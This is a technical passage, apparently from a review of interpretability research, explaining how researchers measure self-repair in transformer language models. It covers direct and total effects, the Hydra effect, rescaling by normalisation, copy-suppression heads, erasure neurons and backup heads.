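Wang and colleagues also did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, the next size up. As in GPT-2 small, only a few heads directly affected the answer, but some of them did not attend to either name, so the circuit found in GPT-2 small may not carry over even to a model this similar.

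## Measuring self-repair in language models

Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The evidence from GPT-2 small covered only a few heads and one kind of sentence. McGrath and colleagues compared the two effects for every layer of a larger model on factual prompts, and Rushing and Nanda did so for single heads in several models on ordinary text.

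### Direct, indirect and total effect

McGrath and colleagues took their definitions from the theory of causation. Let *Y* be the score of the answer, *c* the component's normal output and *c*′ the value that replaces it. Let *r* be the outputs of all the other components in the intact network, and *r*′ their outputs once they have responded to the lesion. Then:

total effect = *Y*(*c*′, *r*′) − *Y*(*c*, *r*)

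direct effect = *Y*(*c*′, *r*) − *Y*(*c*, *r*)

indirect effect = *Y*(*c*, *r*′) − *Y*(*c*, *r*)

To measure the indirect effect, researchers keep the component's output normal but set all later components to the values they would take if it were ablated. In the toy example of a dormant backup, A's indirect effect is +1, which cancels its direct effect of −1.

The direct and indirect effects of an ablation do not always add up to the total effect. Suppose the output is A × B, where A = 1 and B copies A. Removing A sets both to 0, which lowers the output from 1 to 0, a total effect of −1. Setting A to 0 while holding B at 1 gives a direct effect of −1. Setting B to 0 while holding A at 1 gives an indirect effect of −1, so the two effects add up to −2.

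In a transformer they do add up, very nearly, because the final residual stream is a sum. The logit of a token *t* is

logit = (*o*₁·*u* + *o*₂·*u* + … + *o*ₙ·*u*) / *s*

Here *o*₁ to *o*ₙ are the components' outputs at the last position, *u* is the vector for *t* in the unembedding matrix, and *s* is the number by which the network divides the stream to bring it to a standard size. If *s* stays at its value from the intact run, each component's term in the logit depends only on that component's output. For example, if three components' outputs have dot products with *u* of 6, 4 and −2, and *s* is 2, they contribute 3, 2 and −1 to a logit of 4. Removing the first while holding the others fixed leaves a logit of 1, which the experimenter can calculate without running the network again.

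This calculation is called direct logit attribution. Researchers also use "direct effect" for the contribution itself. In this sense, the first component has a direct effect of 3, although zeroing it changes the logit by −3.

Only outputs at the last position appear in the sum. A head's output at an earlier position has no direct effect on the next token and can influence it only if an attention head in a later layer carries the information forward.

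Both teams also subtract the average logit over the vocabulary from every logit, so a lesion that raises all logits equally does not count as a gain for the right answer.

### The self-repair formula

When an experimenter ablates a component, the logit changes for three reasons. The component's own term changes, other components' terms may change in response, and *s* may change. Rushing and Nanda's measure counts the second and third as self-repair:

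self-repair = change in logit − change in the ablated component's direct effect

In their example, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is 0.3. Other results are possible for the same head, and for a head that works against the right token:

| Direct effect before removal | Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No response |
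| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Full repair |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Further damage downstream |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial repair of a harmful contribution |

The meaning of a negative value therefore depends on the head's original direct effect. If the head favoured the right token, a negative value means that later components did worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. If the head opposed the right token, removing it should raise that token's logit by 0.5, and a rise of only 0.2 means that the rest of the network has offset part of the change.

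The example assumes that the replacement value has no direct effect, which is only roughly true with resample ablation. If the replacement added 0.1 to the right token, the head's direct effect would have changed by −0.4, and self-repair would be 0.2.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) split the same quantity into parts. They removed the ten most important name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL, a much larger model with the same design as GPT-2 small, and found 0.97 logits of repair. Heads that normally lower the answer's score lowered it less, which accounted for 0.32. All the remaining heads and MLP layers together accounted for 0.51, and most of the other 0.14 came from the change in *s*.

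The measure also works when a component is damaged but still active. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, with a deliberately poor rounding method. The heads' direct contribution to the logit difference fell by 1.70, but the logit difference itself fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the network made up 1.16.

### The Hydra experiment

McGrath and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their 1,209 prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements, and each stopped just before the fact. For example, "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" should continue with "baseball". They tracked the logit of whichever token the intact model ranked highest.

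For each prompt, the researchers calculated the direct contribution of every attention and MLP layer. They then ablated the layers one at a time by resampling, which replaces a layer's output with its output on a different prompt. Results varied widely between individual replacements, but the ablated layer's direct contribution was close to zero when averaged over 15 alternative prompts.

In most layers, and on most prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than its direct contribution would suggest. One would expect the damage to be at least as large as that contribution, since ablation removes it and may also deprive later layers of information they need. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, so ranking layers by direct contribution would have given a very different order from ranking them by the effect of ablation.

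To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recalculated the direct contributions of all later layers in the damaged network. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, the contribution of attention layer 20 rose substantially. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the score of the top token, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

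A few examples could have been flukes, so they repeated the calculation for every layer and every prompt. They defined the compensatory effect as the sum, over all later layers, of

direct contribution after the ablation − direct contribution before it

They then compared the compensatory effect with the direct contribution removed by the ablation. If later layers compensate for the loss, their response should be larger on prompts where the ablated layer contributed more.

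The result depended on depth. Ablating an early attention layer did a lot of damage, but early layers have almost no direct effect for later layers to restore. In the middle layers, larger removed contributions came with larger responses. This relationship weakened again in the last layers, which have few layers after them to respond.

The fit was closest at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. This figure measures how well the size of the loss predicts the size of the response across prompts, not how much of the loss the network restored. A network that always restored a tenth of the loss would score 100%. The slope of the fitted line gives the share restored. It was below 1 at every layer past layer 13, so compensation was incomplete. At middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the network restored about 70% of the loss. At that rate,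 removing a layer that contributes 2 logits would lower the output by only about 0.6 logits.

The source of the response also shifted with depth. When McGrath and colleagues ablated earlier layers, much of the response came from later attention layers. By layer 22, the MLP layers' response tracked the loss much more closely than the attention layers' did, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLP layers that subtracted less. The image of new heads growing therefore fits worst at the layer where compensation is most predictable.

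For toy models, *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) zeroes one layer, measures the change in every later layer and reports the largest. This score is useful for finding a single layer that responds strongly, but a high score does not show that the network as a whole compensated for the zeroed layer. If one layer gained 1 logit and another lost 1, the largest change would be 1 but the compensatory effect would be 0.

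A network might also respond to any disturbance of a certain size, whatever information it destroyed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested this in an image model by comparing ablations of a block with artificial disturbances of the same size and in the same place, but unrelated to what the block had computed. Compensation depended on the block's content rather than the size of the disturbance. This evidence comes from one vision model, but the same control would suit language models well.

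### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time, because removing a whole layer is a large intervention. They used text from the Pile, the Pythia models' training dataset, because factual prompts are a narrow sample of what a language model does. For Pythia-1B they used one million tokens. At each token they recorded the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token, replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and recorded the change in that logit.

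On average over the million tokens, removing a head from Pythia-1B often reduced performance less than the head's direct effect would predict. This was true even of heads in the last layer. No other head or MLP layer can compensate for those, so the final rescaling must be responsible for the self-repair there.

Most heads have a large direct effect on only a small fraction of tokens, so an average over all tokens mostly reflects cases in which the head does very little. To measure self-repair when a head matters, Rushing and Nanda examined each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. The amount varied considerably between heads, even within one layer. Repair was also incomplete, and removing the heads still reduced performance by a small but noticeable amount.

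The variation between tokens was even larger. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. For heads 22.11 and 20.6, the average showed repair, but individual tokens varied widely, with the logit falling by about as much as the direct effect on some and rising on others. For heads 23.1 and 20.14, the direct effect and the change in the logit had no clear relationship. Rushing and Nanda chose these four heads by hand, so the plots do not show how common each pattern is.

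They had hoped that removing single heads would give cleaner results than removing whole layers, which might have been too drastic, but it did not. They concluded that a rule such as "all late heads are 70% repaired" is false, and that a single mechanism is unlikely to explain self-repair. This is consistent with the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found, which summarised middle layers on one kind of prompt, but it means nobody should use that figure to correct the result of an individual ablation.

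The variation also makes percentages unreliable. If a head contributes 0.01 to a token's logit and the logit rises by 0.2 when the head is removed, self-repair is 0.21, or 2,100% of the direct effect. A few such tokens can dominate an average. Rushing and Nanda limited some of their percentages to between 0 and 100 for this reason, but this changes what the average means. An average of 30% could come from a network that restores 30% of the head's direct effect on every token, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest.

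To avoid the problem of small denominators on individual prompts, Gupta and colleagues average the contribution lost and the fall in the logit difference over all prompts before calculating the share restored. The resulting figure still does not show how much prompts differ.

Their results show that overcorrection is not confined to odd tokens. They removed name-copying heads from Pythia models and tested them on 2,000 Mary-and-John sentences. In three of the models the average logit difference rose slightly:

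| Model | Direct contribution removed | Change in logit difference | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | +0.067 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | +0.226 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | +0.027 | 104% |

In Pythia-1B, where the rise was largest, the removed heads had been contributing about 0.8 of an average logit difference of roughly 5.

### What direct effects leave out

The self-repair formula compares the total damage with a component's direct contribution to the final scores. Rushing and Nanda regard this as a strong limitation of their work. Many components matter because later components use their output, and the formula can be badly misleading for these.

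The duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small, for example, write their signal at the second "John", several words before the end of the sentence, so their direct effect on the answer is zero. Suppose an experimenter removed one of them, and the induction heads, which supply much the same signal, compensated so that the logit fell by only 0.1 instead of 1. The formula would give −0.1 − 0 = −0.1, which counts as slight breakage, even though the network had repaired nine tenths of the damage.

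Because of the same limitation, the Hydra experiment could not show whether the compensating layer had also replaced features that later layers needed. McGrath and colleagues list self-repair of internal features as an open question. In the depth profile, ablating early layers produced no clear compensation, but this measure would have missed most forms of it.

Adding up direct effects can also understate what the responding components do. In the largest Pythia model Gupta and colleagues tested (12 billion parameters), the direct contributions of the remaining heads, excluding those that suppress the answer, rose by only 0.07 in total after the lesion. But when they held the main responding heads at their original outputs, the loss grew by about 0.30. This may partly be because gains in some heads cancelled losses in others. The responding heads can also help through later components, which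 their own direct effects do not include.

The opposite error occurs when a component has a large direct effect but does not influence the answer. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found an example in a small four-layer transformer. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote roughly the opposite of what head 0.2 had written, removing about 91% of it. When the researchers hid head 0.2's output from these six heads, most of the erasure stopped, so the heads were responding to that output.

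They then gave the model the sentence "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which it completed with "bottom". Direct logit attribution indicated that head 0.2 favoured "bottom" over "top". But it indicated the same when they fed the head unrelated text, so the head could not have used the sentence to choose the word.

The self-repair score for such a head would depend on the ablation method. Zeroing the head removes its apparent contribution, and the erasing heads stop subtracting it, so the score would indicate repair of something the head never did. Resampling would replace the head's output with one that favours "bottom" just as much. The direct effect would hardly change, and the score would correctly be close to zero. The score would be too high if the experimenter took the common shortcut of assuming that resampling reduces a head's direct effect to zero.

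Ahmad and colleagues argue that direct logit attribution becomes less reliable the further a component is from the output, and that this explains why researchers have found compensating components only in late layers. They propose measuring total effects instead. The experimenter first disturbs one component, then replaces the output of a later component in the disturbed network and records how much the answer suffers. Doing the same in the undisturbed network gives a baseline:

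change in importance = damage from replacing B when A is disturbed − damage from replacing B when A is intact

This counts every route from B to the answer, including those that pass through other components, but someone has to choose which B to test. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights raise or lower the scores of words such as "true" and "false", so their search was still biased towards components with an obvious connection to the output.

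Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured total effects in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each pair contained a normal Mary-and-John sentence and a prompt with three unrelated names. Putting the normal output of name mover 9.9 into the run with unrelated names raised the logit difference by 2.575. Replacing it in the normal run with the head's output from the other run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294.

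They call the gap of −2.281 an interaction, because it measures how much the head's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. If everything after the head were linear, apart from added constants, the two numbers would be equal. We would expect a negative interaction if other heads can do the same job, but finding one does not identify those heads or prove that they do it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also measured the effect of ablating each backup head with and without the name movers. Some heads did act as backups. Ablating head 10.2 reduced performance by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 without the name movers. Head 11.2 went from reducing performance by 0.36 to improving it by 0.24. But heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, three of the four that copy the right name much as the name movers do, had almost the same effect in both conditions, with differences of at most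 0.02. Heads were originally listed as backups based on the size of their direct contribution after the name movers were removed, so the list could include heads that contributed just as much before.

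## Three mechanisms of self-repair

The self-repair formula gives a single figure that can combine several processes. Researchers have identified three: the network's final rescaling enlarges whatever remains in the residual stream, components that opposed the lost output oppose it less, and other components add more to the answer.

### Rescaling the final stream

A transformer divides its final residual stream by a number *s* proportional to the stream's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Removing a component usually shortens the stream, which lowers *s* and makes every remaining term in the logit larger, even if no other component changes its output.

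The size of this effect depends on the direction of the lost output. Suppose one head's output has length 1 and everything else in the stream adds up to a vector of length 10. If the two point the same way, removing the head shortens the stream from 11 to 10, and the remaining terms grow by 10%. If they are at right angles, the length falls only from about 10.05 to 10, and the remaining terms grow by 0.5%. If they point in opposite directions, the length rises from 9 to 10, and the remaining terms shrink by 10%.

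Rushing and Nanda suggest that components often write in similar directions, especially on tokens where the ablated head strongly promotes the right answer, because other components probably promote it too. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which is unlikely to point in the same direction, so this usually reduces the norm of the residual stream as well.

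They derive the effect for a head in the last layer, with no component after it. Let *v* be the final stream and *u* the right token's vector in the unembedding matrix, so that the logit is *v*·*u*/*s*. Replacing the head's output adds some vector *h* to the stream and changes the divisor to *s*′, so the new logit is (*v*·*u* + *h*·*u*)/*s*′. Rushing and Nanda calculate direct effects with the original divisor, so the change in the head's direct effect is *h*·*u*/*s*. It follows that

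new logit = (*s*/*s*′) × (old logit + change in direct effect)

and, subtracting the old logit from both sides,

change in logit = (*s*/*s*′ − 1) × old logit + (*s*/*s*′) × change in direct effect

For example, if a token has a logit of 15, the ablated head has a direct effect of 0.5 on it, and *s*/*s*′ is 1.02, then rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 to the existing logit and increases the lost direct effect to 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit therefore changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so self-repair is 0.29. A 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss because the logit is thirty times as large as the head's direct effect.

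In the same example, a ratio of about 1.034 would offset the whole loss, and a higher ratio would push the logit above its original value. Zeroing one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M shortened the stream by around 5%, which would raise the example's logit to about 0.26 above its original value. Zeroing a head can therefore raise the right token's logit even when the head's own output favoured that token.

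Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for another last-layer head, head 11.2 in Pythia-160M. In the Pythia models, the attention and MLP layers in each block run in parallel, so no component reads the output of a last-layer head. They ablated the head across a million tokens and examined the 2% on which its direct effect was highest. The ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They chose this head because it shows the effect well. Other heads differ; for example, all three kinds of ablation changed the scale by similar amounts for one last-layer head in GPT-2 small.

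To estimate how much rescaling contributes in general, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers and attributed the rest of the self-repair to the change in *s*. In many layers of several models, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over that head's top 2% of tokens.

Rushing and Nanda stress that this figure is very rough. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging, so the figure may not describe a typical token. It is a share of the direct effect, although their discussion at one point describes it as a share of self-repair. If a head's direct effect is 1 and the network restores 0.6, of which 0.3 comes from rescaling, then rescaling accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the repair.

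Rescaling is also a weak form of repair. It multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it can widen a lead that survives the lesion but cannot change which token ranks highest. It increases the logit difference between two tokens by (*s*/*s*′ − 1) times that difference. If *s*/*s*′ is 1.02, a lead of 10 logits grows by 0.2, but GPT-2 small's average lead of 3.56 on the Mary-and-John sentences would grow by only 0.07. Researchers who track a single logit will therefore usually find more of this repair than those who track a logit difference.

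Transformers also rescale the stream before each layer, so a lesion could make later components appear to respond when only the scale of their input has changed. The evidence suggests this effect is minor. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation in GPT-2 small, their method distinguished the backup heads more clearly. Ahmad and colleagues tested four larger models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on judging whether statements are true, and attribute at most 4.5% of the compensating response they checked to rescaling.

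An experimenter can remove this mechanism by holding *s* at its original value. Rushing and Nanda recommend doing this and avoiding zero ablation. A more drastic option is to use a model without normalisation. Baroni and Schaeffer (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed it from every GPT-2 model with little loss of performance. In the resulting models, direct logit attribution gives exact direct effects, and self-repair through rescaling cannot occur.

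### Released suppression in attention heads

GPT-2 small's two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, suppressed the correct name less once the name movers were removed. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using head 10.7 as its main example.

In copy suppression, earlier components first predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, they predict "love" again. The suppressing head then attends to the earlier "love", and its output lowers that token's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

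The attention step works because the head's query comes from the residual stream at the current position, which by layer 10 already contains a partial prediction. McDougall and colleagues gave head 10.7 a query made from a single token's unembedding vector and compared it with the keys of every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the token itself. They also calculated the head's output when it attends to only one token. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

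The head behaves similarly on ordinary web text. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, and 80% of the sample met their criteria for all three steps. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. A stricter version, in which the head's attention could depend only on how strongly the stream pointed towards each token, preserved 25%, or 61% after adjustments. Copy suppression therefore seems to be the head's main role, but the strength of the current prediction does not fully determine where the head attends.

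On the Mary-and-John sentences, heads 10.7 and 11.10 suppress the "Mary" that the name movers have written into the stream. McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to these two heads with the name movers' output on sentences with unrelated names. Head 10.7 then gave the right name only 0.08 more attention than the wrong one, and head 11.10 only 0.0006 more. A head that lowers both names equally doesn't change the logit difference between them, so when the name movers stop raising the right name, these heads also stop lowering it relative to the wrong one. The suppressor in the toy networks works the same way.

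McDougall and colleagues then measured how much of the repair comes from these two heads. They recorded every later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before and after ablating the name movers, and calculated

share of head *c* = change in the contribution of *c* / total change over all later heads

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of the increase in the later heads' contributions. If that increase were 2 logits, for example, these two heads would account for 0.78 logits of it. The 39% is a share of this increase, which excludes rescaling and the MLP layers, so it does not mean that copy suppression restores 39% of what the name movers contributed.

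The same mechanism can also make a head suppress more. Once head 10.7 has lowered a token's score, the residual stream predicts that token less strongly, so head 11.10 has less to suppress. If 10.7 is ablated, the prediction reaches 11.10 at full strength, and 11.10 often suppresses it instead. The two heads therefore back each other up in suppression, even though both suppress less when the name movers are ablated.

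### Erasure neurons

MLP layers can also counteract earlier output, as many of the later ones did in the Hydra experiment. McGrath and colleagues called this erasure, and Rushing and Nanda traced it to individual neurons. In their usage, a neuron erases a head's output only if it responds to that output. If an earlier component drives the head and the neuron separately, in opposite directions, ablating the head doesn't change the neuron's output, so nothing is repaired.

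Researchers ablated attention head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, just before the final MLP layer, and selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most. On each of these tokens, the neuron that contributed most to the repair had usually been lowering the correct token's logit in the intact model, and it did so less after the ablation. The final MLP layer as a whole nearly always favoured the correct token, so this suppression is visible only in individual neurons.

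A few neurons can account for much of the self-repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 in Llama-7B, the single most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens they examined. In the three other models they tested, the neurons that repaired most had typically been erasing support for the right token before the ablation. In Llama-7B, this was true on average of only the top neuron, so many of the other helpful neurons must have increased their support for the right token instead of erasing less of it.

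Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the layer change by small amounts that largely cancel out, while the other 60% hardly respond. Because some neurons make the loss worse, the combined contribution of the most helpful ones can exceed the total repair.

The neurons that contribute most to self-repair also differ between prompts. Rushing and Nanda took the tokens where head 10.11 in Pythia-160M was repaired most strongly, and listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each one. No neuron appeared in the top ten on more than 16% of these tokens. They suspect that different neurons erase different kinds of prediction, which would help explain why self-repair varies so much between tokens. Because the neurons vary, an experimenter cannot block erasure repair in general by freezing one short list of them.

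### Larger contributions from other heads

When the name movers predict a name, suppressors attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. Suppressors lower the score of a name they attend to, while backup heads raise it. Ablating the name movers therefore makes suppressors attend to "Mary" less and backup heads attend to it more, and both changes raise its score.

McDougall and colleagues found this contrast in the weights of GPT-2 small. For each of 141 names, they calculated what each name mover would output when copying that name, then ranked all the names by how strongly this output would make a later head attend to them. The copied name tended to rank near the top for suppressors and near the bottom for backup heads. On this account, the name movers normally keep the backup heads from attending to the right name, and ablating the name movers removes that effect.

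It is less clear what the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues tested whether they respond to the name itself, as suppressors partly do, by removing the part of the name movers' output that points along the right name's unembedding vector and letting only the rest affect the later heads' queries. Most backup heads contributed about as much as before, so some other part of the output must control them, but the researchers could not identify what information it carries.

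Gupta and colleagues found evidence of a less direct route in the Pythia models. They removed the name-copying heads' output only from the input of selected later heads. The suppressors opposed the right name less, as they do after a full ablation. The backup heads hardly responded, although a full ablation makes them contribute more. In these models, suppressors seem to respond to the missing output itself, while backup heads seem to respond to wider changes that the ablation causes elsewhere. This is some evidence against the idea that the name movers directly control the backup heads' attention, but the two experiments used different models.

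The backup heads' response depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage the lesion does. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how much the effect of ablating each one grew after they removed the name movers. The backup heads were mostly near the top, with a score of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation from the other heads and 0.5 is chance. The researchers then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When they removed these sets instead, the average score was 0.40.

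Rushing and Nanda's iterative inference hypothesis is a speculative explanation for why later heads can compensate for an ablated one. Many components may each reduce the error in the model's current guess, instead of carrying out a fixed step in a long circuit. For example, an early component might write a signal to the residual stream that a name needs copying. The first head able to do this copies the name, then writes a signal that the task is complete. If an experimenter ablates that head, the first signal remains in the stream, and a later head can act on it.

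Rushing and Nanda supported this idea by finding heads that respond to their own output. When they added three times the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium to the residual stream that the head reads, it contributed less to the right token, and adding more reduced its contribution further. But some other heads contributed more after the same change. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that induction heads and previous-token heads are not repaired. The hypothesis may therefore apply to late steps such as copying a name, which many heads can do, but not to the earlier steps that a circuit depends on.

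### Adding the parts together

Gupta and colleagues combine the three mechanisms in one exact account of the logit difference. They define five quantities:

- The deficit, D, is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose.
- The release, R, is the reduction in the copy-suppression heads' opposition.
- The backup response, B, is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLP layers.
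- The normalisation term, N, is the change in the logit difference that these contributions leave unexplained, which comes from the final rescaling.
- The harm, H, is the fall in the logit difference.

They calculate all the contributions with the value of *s* from the intact run, so a change in scale affects only N. The quantities are then related by

H = D − R − B − N

Total repair is D − H, which equals R + B + N. Any of the three terms can be negative, in which case it adds to the harm.

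When Gupta and colleagues removed ten name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL, R was 0.32 and B was 0.51. Total repair was 0.97, which leaves 0.14 for N. The suppressors had lowered the intact model's logit difference by 0.41, or about 9% of its value, so an R of 0.32 means that removing the heads eliminated more than three quarters of this suppression.

These proportions depend on how many heads are ablated. Release can contribute at most 0.41 unless the suppressors begin to promote the right name, so it soon reaches its limit. With twenty or more heads ablated, the backup response was at least twice as large as the release. Rescaling never contributed more than 0.21, and beyond about 140 heads it made the damage slightly worse.

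The terms can also add up to more than the deficit. In Pythia-410M, release contributed 0.583, other heads and MLP layers 0.161, and rescaling 0.120, so the harm was 0.797 − 0.583 − 0.161 − 0.120 = −0.067, meaning the logit difference rose slightly. Release accounted for most of the repair in this model, whereas in Pythia-1B it was slightly negative and other attention heads provided nearly all of the repair.

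### Why the shares differ between studies

The published percentages look inconsistent partly because they are shares of different things.

| Source | Mechanism | Share | Share of what | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Rescaling | About 30% | The ablated head's direct effect, limited to 0–100% on each token | Right token's logit |
| McDougall and colleagues | Two copy-suppression heads | 39% | Changes in all later heads | Logit difference |
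| Gupta and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | Copy-suppression heads | 33% | All repair | Logit difference |
| Gupta and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | Rescaling | 14% | All repair | Logit difference |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Rescaling | At most 4.5% | The compensating response they checked | Difference between average logits of opposite answers |

Two results can agree or disagree depending on the denominator. If we leave rescaling out of the GPT-2 XL total, as McDougall and colleagues did for GPT-2 small, the copy-suppression heads' share rises from 33% to 39% (0.32/0.83), the same as in GPT-2 small. The match is a coincidence, because the GPT-2 XL total still includes MLP layers and the two experiments removed different heads from different models. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues reported for middle layers is a share of the lost contribution and leaves out rescaling.

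Experimental design also affects the measured contribution of each mechanism. Rushing and Nanda selected the tokens on which a head's direct effect was highest. On these tokens, the head's output is more likely to align with the rest of the residual stream, so removing it is more likely to reduce the stream's norm. They also measured a single logit, which rescaling affects more than it affects a logit difference. The position of the ablated head limits which mechanisms are possible, because only rescaling can compensate for a head that no later component reads. The task matters because copy suppression requires a predicted token that has already appeared in the text, as the right name always has in the Mary-and-John sentences. In most of the factual prompts that McGrath and colleagues used, such as the one about Honus Wagner's sport, the answer has not appeared, so copy suppression would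 have had little effect.

The categories do not match the mechanisms exactly. Gupta and colleagues count release only in heads they identified as copy suppressors. If an erasure neuron erases less after the lesion, or a suppressing head their tests missed suppresses less, they count the improvement as part of the backup response. Some of the 0.51 in GPT-2 XL may therefore be released suppression. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that existed before the lesion.

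## Whether function is rerouted or opposition is released

Suppose removing the name movers from GPT-2 small raises another head's contribution to the correct name by 1 logit. A rise from 0 to 1 means the head has taken over some of the lost function, while a rise from −1 to 0 means it has only stopped opposing output that is now missing. Both changes add 1 logit to the correct name, so an experimenter who measures only how much of the score remains cannot tell them apart.

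A rise from 0 to 1 means the function has been rerouted through a different component. A rise from −1 to 0 means opposition has been released, which Ahmad and colleagues propose as the general explanation of self-repair. The rise could also be an artefact of forcing the network into a state that no input would produce.

### Rerouting

The most developed account of rerouting is Rushing and Nanda's iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the first attention head to detect a signal for copying a name copies it, then adds a second signal marking the copying as complete. If that head is removed, the first signal remains without the second, so a later head copies the name. The hypothesis fits the observation that a transformer builds up its prediction gradually and can still predict fairly accurately when an experimenter removes its last layer.

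In its simplest form, the later head's output is request × (1 − done). With a request of 1, the output is 0 in the intact network and 1 after the lesion, as with the toy dormant backup. The later head follows the same rule in both cases, so it doesn't have to detect damage or have been trained to handle it. This would also explain why backup heads sometimes move names on ordinary text in an intact network.

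If heads write a "done" signal, a head that reads its own output should do less, as head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium did. Rushing and Nanda call such heads self-repressing, but they also found self-reinforcing heads, which do more when they read their own output, and heads that seem to mix the two. Feeding a head its own output tests only whether it responds to itself, whereas repair requires a later head to respond to an earlier one.

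The backup heads provide more direct evidence, since they began to copy names when given the name movers' input. However, that input lacks everything the layers in between would have added, so the experiment cannot show whether the heads responded to a missing "done" signal or to some other change.

Attempts to find the signal have failed. McDougall and colleagues could not identify what controls the backup heads in GPT-2 small. In the Pythia models, the backup heads hardly responded when Gupta and colleagues hid the name-copying heads' output from them. If the backup heads directly read a "done" signal in that output, hiding it should have activated them. Any such signal must therefore pass through other components, at least in the Pythia models.

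Some tasks, such as those of induction heads and previous-token heads, also seem to have no backup head. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks are so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them, and that others are too complex or demanding for several heads to perform. They also note that the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small belong to a multi-step circuit that later layers could not easily repeat.

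### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues object to the usual experiment because it compares only two conditions, with and without the component. Two conditions are not enough to tell whether a later component switches on when it is needed or always responds in proportion to its input. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the earlier component gradually and measured how later ones responded.

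Four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The score was the margin between the average logits of the right and wrong answer words, such as "True" and "False". The analysis included only pairs in which a model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

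They first looked for the neurons that carry the verdict, which they call the core, and found one such neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Replacing the core's activation with its activation on the partner statement reduced the margin, summed over true and false statements, by 52.7% (Llama) to 56.6% (Mistral).

A swap replaces evidence for the right answer with evidence for the wrong one, so if the core alone determined the verdict, the swap would reverse the margin, a loss of 200%. These figures therefore do not mean that the core supplies more than half of the verdict. If the margin falls in proportion to the change in the core, removing the core's information without reversing it would reduce the margin by only a little over a quarter. This is still a large share for one or two neurons, and it might be larger if later components did not compensate.

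The dose scale turns the swap into a graded intervention. If the core's activation is *a* on a statement and *a*′ on its partner, the experimenter writes in

(*a* + *a*′)/2 + dose × (*a* − *a*′)/2

The toy head from the introduction writes 12 for one answer and 8 for the other. On a sentence where it normally writes 12, its output is 10 + 2 × dose. A dose of +½ therefore lowers the output to 11, and a dose of −3 lowers it to 4, which neither kind of sentence normally produces.

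To measure a later component's total effect, the experimenter first sets the core to the chosen dose on both statements (at +½, the toy head writes 11 for one and 9 for the other). The experimenter then replaces the later component's activation in this altered network with the one it has on the partner statement. The component's contribution is the resulting fall in the margin. It is positive if the component was supporting the right answer and negative if the component was opposing it, in which case the margin rises.

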